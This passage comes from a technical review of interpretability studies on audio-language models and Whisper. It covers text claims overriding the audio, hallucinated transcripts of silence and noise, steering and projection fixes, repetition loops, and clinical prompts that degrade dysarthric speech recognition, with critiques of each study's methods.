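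The researchers then asked the model to describe the speaker in its own words. They blocked attention to the claim in layers 10 to 21 and repeated the block for each new token. Each table cell gives the result for emotion, then for gender.

| Layers blocked | Names the false label | Accuracy with a true claim | Accuracy from the claim without audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.767 / 0.933 | 0.567 / 1.000 |
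| Late layers | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.900 / 1.000 | 0.467 / 1.000 |
| Middle layers | 0.375 / 0.433 | 0.900 / 1.000 | 0.567 / 1.000 |
| All layers | 0.182 / 0.300 | 0.667 / 0.933 | 0.533 / 0.900 |

With the middle layers blocked, the model named the true emotion in 50.0% of its descriptions and the true gender in 56.7%, up from zero for both. Accuracy also rose slightly when the claim was true, so the block did not simply damage the output. The samples appear small, at about 24 descriptions for emotion and 30 for gender, judging from the percentages and their intervals. The 95% interval for the false emotion label runs from 0.21 to 0.57.

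The last column of the table shows that without any audio, the model still named the claimed gender every time, even with the middle layers blocked. The claim could therefore still influence the answer despite the block. With audio present, the block weakened that influence enough for the model to follow the voice in about half the cases, as one would expect if the two sources were competing.

It is less clear that this experiment demonstrates a relay. The paper's method diagram shows a block on the generated tokens only, which would leave the question tokens with access to the claim. If so, the generated tokens must have got much of their information directly from the claim, and the relay through the question was not enough to maintain the false answer. The multiple-choice results are better evidence for the relay because there the researchers compared the direct route with all routes together.

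Banerjee and colleagues tested whether depth matters by blocking the same connections in late layers. It would also help to block attention in the middle layers to an equally long but irrelevant part of the prompt, which would test whether the effect is specific to the claim. A knockout changes the model's computation as well as the information it receives. For this reason, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how models link the names of options to their descriptions, also blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers.

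Using the knockout as a repair weakens true claims along with false ones. Banerjee and colleagues did not test cases where the model should follow the text because the voice is ambiguous and the text is reliable.

### How the answer format affects the result

In Banerjee and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, blocking all positions after the claim reduced text dominance from 0.983 to 0.150 for emotion and from 0.933 to 0.283 for gender. Blocking the answer position alone had no effect. These results contradict their statement that the knockout's effect appears only in free-form generation, from which they conclude that multiple-choice benchmarks may miss interventions of this kind.

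The successful tests in the two formats also differed in how they applied the block. The multiple-choice test blocked every layer at all positions after the claim, while the free-form test worked best in the middle layers and repeated the block as the model wrote. Isolating the effect of the format would require blocking the middle layers at all positions after the claim in both tests.

The answer format is still likely to matter. A list of options adds tokens that can carry information from the claim to later tokens, and scoring a single letter leaves only one position at which to intervene on the answer directly. In a free description, the model can attend to the claim or the recording again as it generates each token.

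A model's multiple-choice answers can also depend on how the options are labelled. Hsu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Omni answer two-way questions with the letters X and Y, then swapped which letter stood for which answer. In three of four comparisons, the model chose the same answer both times less than 75% of the time. When they made the model's late-layer attention to the speech more concentrated, the gap between the two letters' logits grew whichever letter was correct, so an intervention can make a model more decisive without making it more accurate.

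Changes to the instructions and generation settings can have a similar effect. Hsu and colleagues tried merging audio tokens inside Qwen2.5-Omni to correct reasoning errors that occurred only with spoken questions. Merging corrected 26 of 178 such errors under one set of instructions and settings, and 99 of 233 under another.

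## Acoustic evidence and language guesses in speech recognition

A speech recogniser can write a word that nobody said even when its prompt contains no false claim. It predicts each word from the sound and the words it has already written, so the text that can outweigh the sound is mainly its own output. In the clearest cases, it writes a fluent sentence from a recording that contains no speech.

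### How a recogniser chooses a word

Most of this research uses Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recogniser. Its encoder turns a 30-second window of sound into 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. Its decoder generates the transcript one token at a time. In each decoder layer, cross-attention draws on the encoder's vectors and self-attention draws on the tokens generated so far, so a wrong word becomes part of the context for every later word.

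Suppose someone says "We served the curry with white lice". An ideal recogniser would add the evidence from the preceding words to the evidence from the sound:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{lice})}{P(\text{rice})} = \ln\frac{P(\text{lice}\mid\text{words})}{P(\text{rice}\mid\text{words})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{lice})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{rice})}.$$

If the preceding words make "rice" 200 times as likely as "lice", but the sound favours "lice" by 20 to 1, the natural log-odds of "lice" against "rice" are −5.3 + 3.0 = −2.3. The recogniser therefore gives "rice" a probability of 91% and writes it. The table also includes an equally clear recording of "rice" and a second sentence in which the preceding words make "lice" five times as likely as "rice".

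| | "We served the curry with white …" | "The comb was full of white …" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound of "lice" | −2.3 | +4.6 |
| Sound of "rice" | −8.3 | −1.4 |

In the first sentence, changing the sound moves the score by 6, but the recogniser writes "rice" both times. It used the sound, but the preceding words outweighed it. Favouring the context is often right, because people who make an unclear sound at that point nearly always mean "rice". A clearer recording that favoured "lice" by 1,000 to 1 would raise the total to +1.6 and change the answer to "lice".

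The context is harder to hold fixed here than with a written note, because the recording also contains the preceding words. An experimenter can splice the same audio of "lice" into both sentences and force the decoder to continue from a chosen prefix. But the encoder processes the whole recording, so its vectors for "lice" may already reflect the surrounding words.

### The decoder as a weak language model

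*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (Reid, 2023), a blog post, is an early source for the view that Whisper's decoder has learned which words tend to follow others. Reid gave the smallest Whisper model an input containing only padding and supplied the first word of the transcript. The decoder's predictions for the second word followed common English word pairs. Reid calls the decoder a weak language model, although it was trained only on speech paired with transcripts.

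In ordinary speech, the audio could still override these expectations. When Reid replaced half a second of the encoder's output with its output for padding, the words "answer hot questions" disappeared and the transcript read "The show where celebrities while feeding even hotter wings". A decoder that weighted fluency above the audio would have supplied a verb. This is a single example from a model with 39 million parameters, so it shows only that the decoder doesn't always fill a gap.

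### Transcripts of silence and noise

In speech recognition, a hallucination is a fluent transcript with no basis in the recording. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of environmental sound, noise and silence. The model produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Such phrases, along with credits for subtitle writers, suggest that the model was trained on video captions.

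The hallucinated words come from the model's expectations, but the audio still affects when they appear. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 files to different lengths. Whisper hallucinated on 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. When Whisper produced text for a resized file, it matched the original file's text less than a third of the time. A few outputs describe the sound, such as "meow", which are closer to captions than to language guesses.

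Whisper sometimes transcribes non-speech audio into coherent words, which raises the question of whether it registers that nobody is speaking. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Whisper's decoder states to distinguish speech from non-speech, using clips of both kinds that Whisper had transcribed into coherent words. The probes distinguished them perfectly from layer 10 to layer 28. However, the probes used the decoder state at the end of the transcript, where the decoder can also attend to everything it has written, so a probe could succeed by recognising "thanks for watching" and similar phrases. Probing before the first word would remove this shortcut.

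The same study reports that a probe can predict hallucinations on real speech from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings, with 93.4% accuracy for Whisper and 70.2% for Qwen2-Audio. The probe separated perfect transcripts from those with the highest word error rate (the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number spoken). This counts a badly misheard sentence as a hallucination, so the result is about poor transcripts in general.

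### Where contextual errors arise

Glazer and colleagues also tested the conflict in the "lice" example. They synthesised 700 sentences in which an unexpected word sounds like a more plausible one. Whisper large-v3 wrote the plausible word in 153 of them, and Qwen2-Audio, whose decoder is a full language model, did so in 251. Because the unexpected word was always the right one, these rates are weak evidence of how often relying on context would cause errors in ordinary speech.

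For each error, Glazer and colleagues replaced the activations of individual components with activations from white noise, or blended the two. This restored the spoken word in 136 of Whisper's 153 errors and 176 of Qwen2-Audio's 251. Interventions in the encoder corrected 130 and 171 errors respectively, and interventions in the decoder corrected 126 and 147. They conclude that the encoder also carries contextual expectations, and that the usual view that the encoder handles acoustics and the decoder handles language is too simple.

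The conclusion is plausible, since the encoder can relate distant parts of a recording, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the percentages suggest. The totals imply that at least 120 of Whisper's errors could be fixed in either the encoder or the decoder, so it is hard to attribute them to one. A sentence also seems to count as restored if any of the tested components restores it, and Whisper has 160 attention and feed-forward blocks, not counting individual heads. If 100 interventions each had an independent 2% chance of switching between two close candidates, at least one would succeed in 87% of sentences. Applying the same interventions to sentences that Whisper got right would show how often they change the word by chance.

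Probes of the encoder's last layer offer some independent support. They identified which of two categories, such as fruits and clothing, a spoken word belonged to with an average accuracy of 85.6%. Sound may explain part of this accuracy, because countries were the easiest category and many of their names are long or end in "-ia".

The logit lens shows at which layer the decoder's prediction of a word emerges. In both Qwen2-Audio and Whisper, the probability of the output token stayed low until about layer 20 of 32 and then rose steeply. From around layer 25, the other leading candidates also sounded more like that token. The following token entered the top ten candidates at about layer 21 in Qwen2-Audio and about layer 29 in Whisper. This could be a language guess, but the decoder can also attend to the following word in the recording.

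Skipping the encoder's last layers and passing an unfinished representation to the decoder shows what the decoder falls back on when the acoustic evidence is unusable. For a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", decoding from layer 26 of Whisper's encoder produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Qwen2-Audio produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" from at least one layer for 390 of 400 recordings in three languages. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the model memorised it from a collection of acted emotional speech. The decoder never receives these half-processed states in normal use, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens.

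### Repetition

Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating the same words. Interventions by Glazer and colleagues suggest that this depends on the decoder's cross-attention rather than on its self-attention copying earlier output. On 102 Japanese and English recordings that tend to cause repetition, changing the self-attention or feed-forward outputs had no measurable effect. Patching the cross-attention output in layer 23 with states from a clean recording stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and layer 18 fixed another 13%. Targeting only a single head in layer 18 stopped it in 78.1%.

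This is the study's most specific causal result, and it suggests that loops begin when the decoder stops tracking its position in the audio. The study measured whether the repetition stopped, not whether the repaired transcripts were correct. They may contain errors, because a patch from another recording also brings in information about that recording's words. Comparing word error rates before and after the patch would show whether it made the transcripts more accurate.

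### Reducing hallucinations from inside Whisper

Two studies from 2026 tried to prevent hallucinations by editing Whisper's internal states. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues edited the encoder's states. They trained a classifier to separate non-speech clips that caused hallucinations from those that didn't, then selected the sparse features with the largest weights. In Whisper large-v3, they shifted ten features by several times their average activation.

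Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, worked on the decoder. They subtracted the states of correctly rejected clips from those of hallucinating ones and found the main directions along which the two differ. If the rows of $B$ are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the edit is

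$$h' = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component of $h$ along those directions. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and the only direction is $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. A gated version makes the edit only if Whisper's estimated probability that the clip contains no speech is above a low threshold.

The table gives Whisper large-v3's hallucination rates on UrbanSound8K, a set of city noises, and its word error rates on the easier part of LibriSpeech.

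| Method | Hallucination rate (%) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature steering, last encoder layer | 96.0 → 30.7 | 2.1 → 2.4 |
| Feature steering, encoder layers 26 and 32 | 96.0 → 19.9 | 2.1 → 3.7 |
| Projection, always on | 76.1 → 0.9 | 4.1 → 13.0 |
| Projection, gated | 76.1 → 2.7 | 4.1 → 6.2 |

The starting rates differ partly because the studies define hallucination differently. Aparin and colleagues count every non-speech clip that passes Whisper's built-in filter, which rejects a clip only if the no-speech probability is high and the model's confidence in its text is low. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala reject clips based on the no-speech probability alone and count any text that remains.

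Aparin and colleagues cut the rate across all their non-speech test clips from 86.9% to 27.3% in large-v3 and from 72.6% to 14.1% in Whisper small. They describe the loss in transcription accuracy as small. This is fair for English with one steered layer, but not for Chinese. On one Chinese test set, the character error rate of large-v3 rose from 9.3% to 42.9% with one steered layer and to 59.9% with two, probably because the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese speech.

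A low hallucination rate doesn't show that the steered features cause hallucinations, because general damage to the model can also lower it. When Aparin and colleagues steered the first encoder layer of Whisper small, the hallucination rate fell to 0.9%, but the word error rate on clean English speech rose to 124%. Steering the last layer gave much better results, since the model could still mostly transcribe English. Those results show that the features influence whether a clip passes the filter, but they don't explain where the invented words come from.

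The projection has a similar limitation. Averaged over three model sizes and three test sets, it reduced hallucinations from 31.3% to 2.4% when always on and to 3.7% with the gate. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that it did so by raising the no-speech probability, so that Whisper discarded more transcripts. They also report that in large-v3, the always-on version discarded about 11% of real speech and the gated version 1.4% to 2.9%. The directions the projection removes may have more to do with rejecting clips than with generating text.

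Simpler methods also reduce hallucinations. In Whisper medium, lowering the rejection threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 cut hallucinations from 29.5% to 13.1% and discarded only 0.8% of real speech. The projection at the usual threshold cut them to 5.1% but discarded 7.0% of real speech. For large-v3, a separate speech detector that removes non-speech before transcription cut the average hallucination rate to 5.2%, compared with 4.1% for the gated projection. The detector discarded no speech in the LibriSpeech tests.

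Aparin and colleagues also cite Calm-Whisper, an earlier method that switches off a few attention heads in the decoder. This alone lowered the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K to 24.1%. Changes to encoder features, decoder heads and decoder states all reduce hallucinations, so success with any one of them is poor evidence that hallucinations start there.

### Detecting hallucinations in real speech

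Hallucinations are easy to count in clips without speech, but they also occur in the middle of real speech, where they are hard to tell from mishearings. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 Whisper large-v3 transcripts of company earnings calls. Human annotators had marked about 24% of the transcripts as containing hallucinations.

A classifier that read the whole sequence of decoder states reached an AUROC of 85.0% on the test set. A classifier based on text features did slightly better, at 87.8%, but it needed the correct transcript, which is not available in deployment. Combining the two gave 90.0%. The paper says that the decoder-state classifier beats the text classifier on F1, but it bases this on the decoder-state classifier's cross-validation score of 65.5%, against 62.8% for the text classifier. On the test set, the decoder-state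 classifier scored 62.1%, about the same as the text classifier.

The signal was spread across the middle layers of the decoder, and average states were more informative than peaks, so it was not confined to one layer or moment. Jasiński and colleagues did not change any of these states, so their detector may be detecting a consequence of hallucination, such as general uncertainty, rather than a cause. It would still be just as useful as a warning. About 42% of its warnings on the test set were false.

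### A clinical prompt that worsens transcription

Written context can also harm transcription when it does not contradict the recording. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested this on 11,218 recordings of people with dysarthria, a motor disorder that makes speech hard to understand. The recordings come with clinicians' ratings of features such as imprecise consonants and breathiness. Adding the diagnosis and ratings to the prompt raised the word error rate of Gemma-4-E2B, a small audio language model from Google, from 30.2% to 37.2%.

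Another speaker's profile was no better than the right one, and unrelated text of the same length did almost as much harm, so the profile's content was not the problem. Generic transcription instructions of that length gave results closest to those without a profile. The transcripts are context-driven, but this is not text dominance, because the model isn't following a claim.

*Mechanistic Insights into Audio-Language Models for Impaired Speech* (2026) traced the effect in the same model with activation patching. The researchers ran each recording with and without the clinical profile. In the run with the profile, they replaced the residual stream at the last input token in one middle layer with the residual stream from the same position in the run without it. This closed 57–60% of the gap in word error rate. If the gap was the 7 points that Moure and colleagues found, the patch would lower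 the error rate to about 33%.

So most of the harm passes through one position midway through the model, and the recording still contained enough information for a better transcript. But the state at that position shapes how the model begins its reply, so the patch may do more to restore the transcription task than the model's use of the sound. Clinical prompts made the larger Gemma-4-12B refuse about 24% of recordings, up from 2.4%, often because it treated the spoken words as a request. Moure and colleagues cap the error for each recording at 100%. If one recording in ten went from a 30% error rate to complete failure, that alone would produce the 7-point rise in Gemma-4-E2B. Counting refusals, added text and misheard words separately would show which of these the patch repairs.

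The remaining 40% or so is also unexplained. The model can still attend to the clinical profile from each new word's position, and the patch doesn't affect that attention.

A second experiment split the coordinates of the patched state into two groups. About 27 coordinates were enough to identify the prompt with 99.8% accuracy, but patching only these closed 1–10% of the gap. Patching the other 1,516 closed 40–59%. The coordinates that identify the prompt therefore account for little of the damage. However, they are less than 2% of the total, so their effect per coordinate is at least comparable to that of the rest. Patching 27 random coordinates would be a fairer comparison.

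The researchers also trained a linear correction that predicts and removes the shift without a second run. It closed 60% of the gap. Like the patch, it shows that the damage is reversible but not why the prompt causes it.

A plausible reason clinical profiles harmed Gemma-4-E2B's transcription is that the model was unfamiliar with such prompts. After Moure and colleagues fine-tuned it on recordings with and without profiles, its error rate fell to 20.4% and the profiles no longer did any harm. The model still made little use of the profiles' contents, since its error rate was only about 0.4 points lower with the right profile than with a wrong one.

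They also report that the profile lowers the error rate on the hardest recordings by 9.2 points, but they define these as the recordings on which the version without a profile did worst. Any second system with the same average accuracy and partly different mistakes would do better on those recordings and worse on the easy ones, which is the pattern they found.

Two other models, Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen3-Omni, barely changed with the clinical profile. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), prompting lowered GPT-4o's average error rate on four speakers with severe dysarthria from 60.7% to 52.7%, but did not consistently help Gemini 2.5. A minimal prompt gave GPT-4o most of that benefit, lowering its error rate to 54.5%, so here too, having a prompt seems to have mattered more than how detailed it was.
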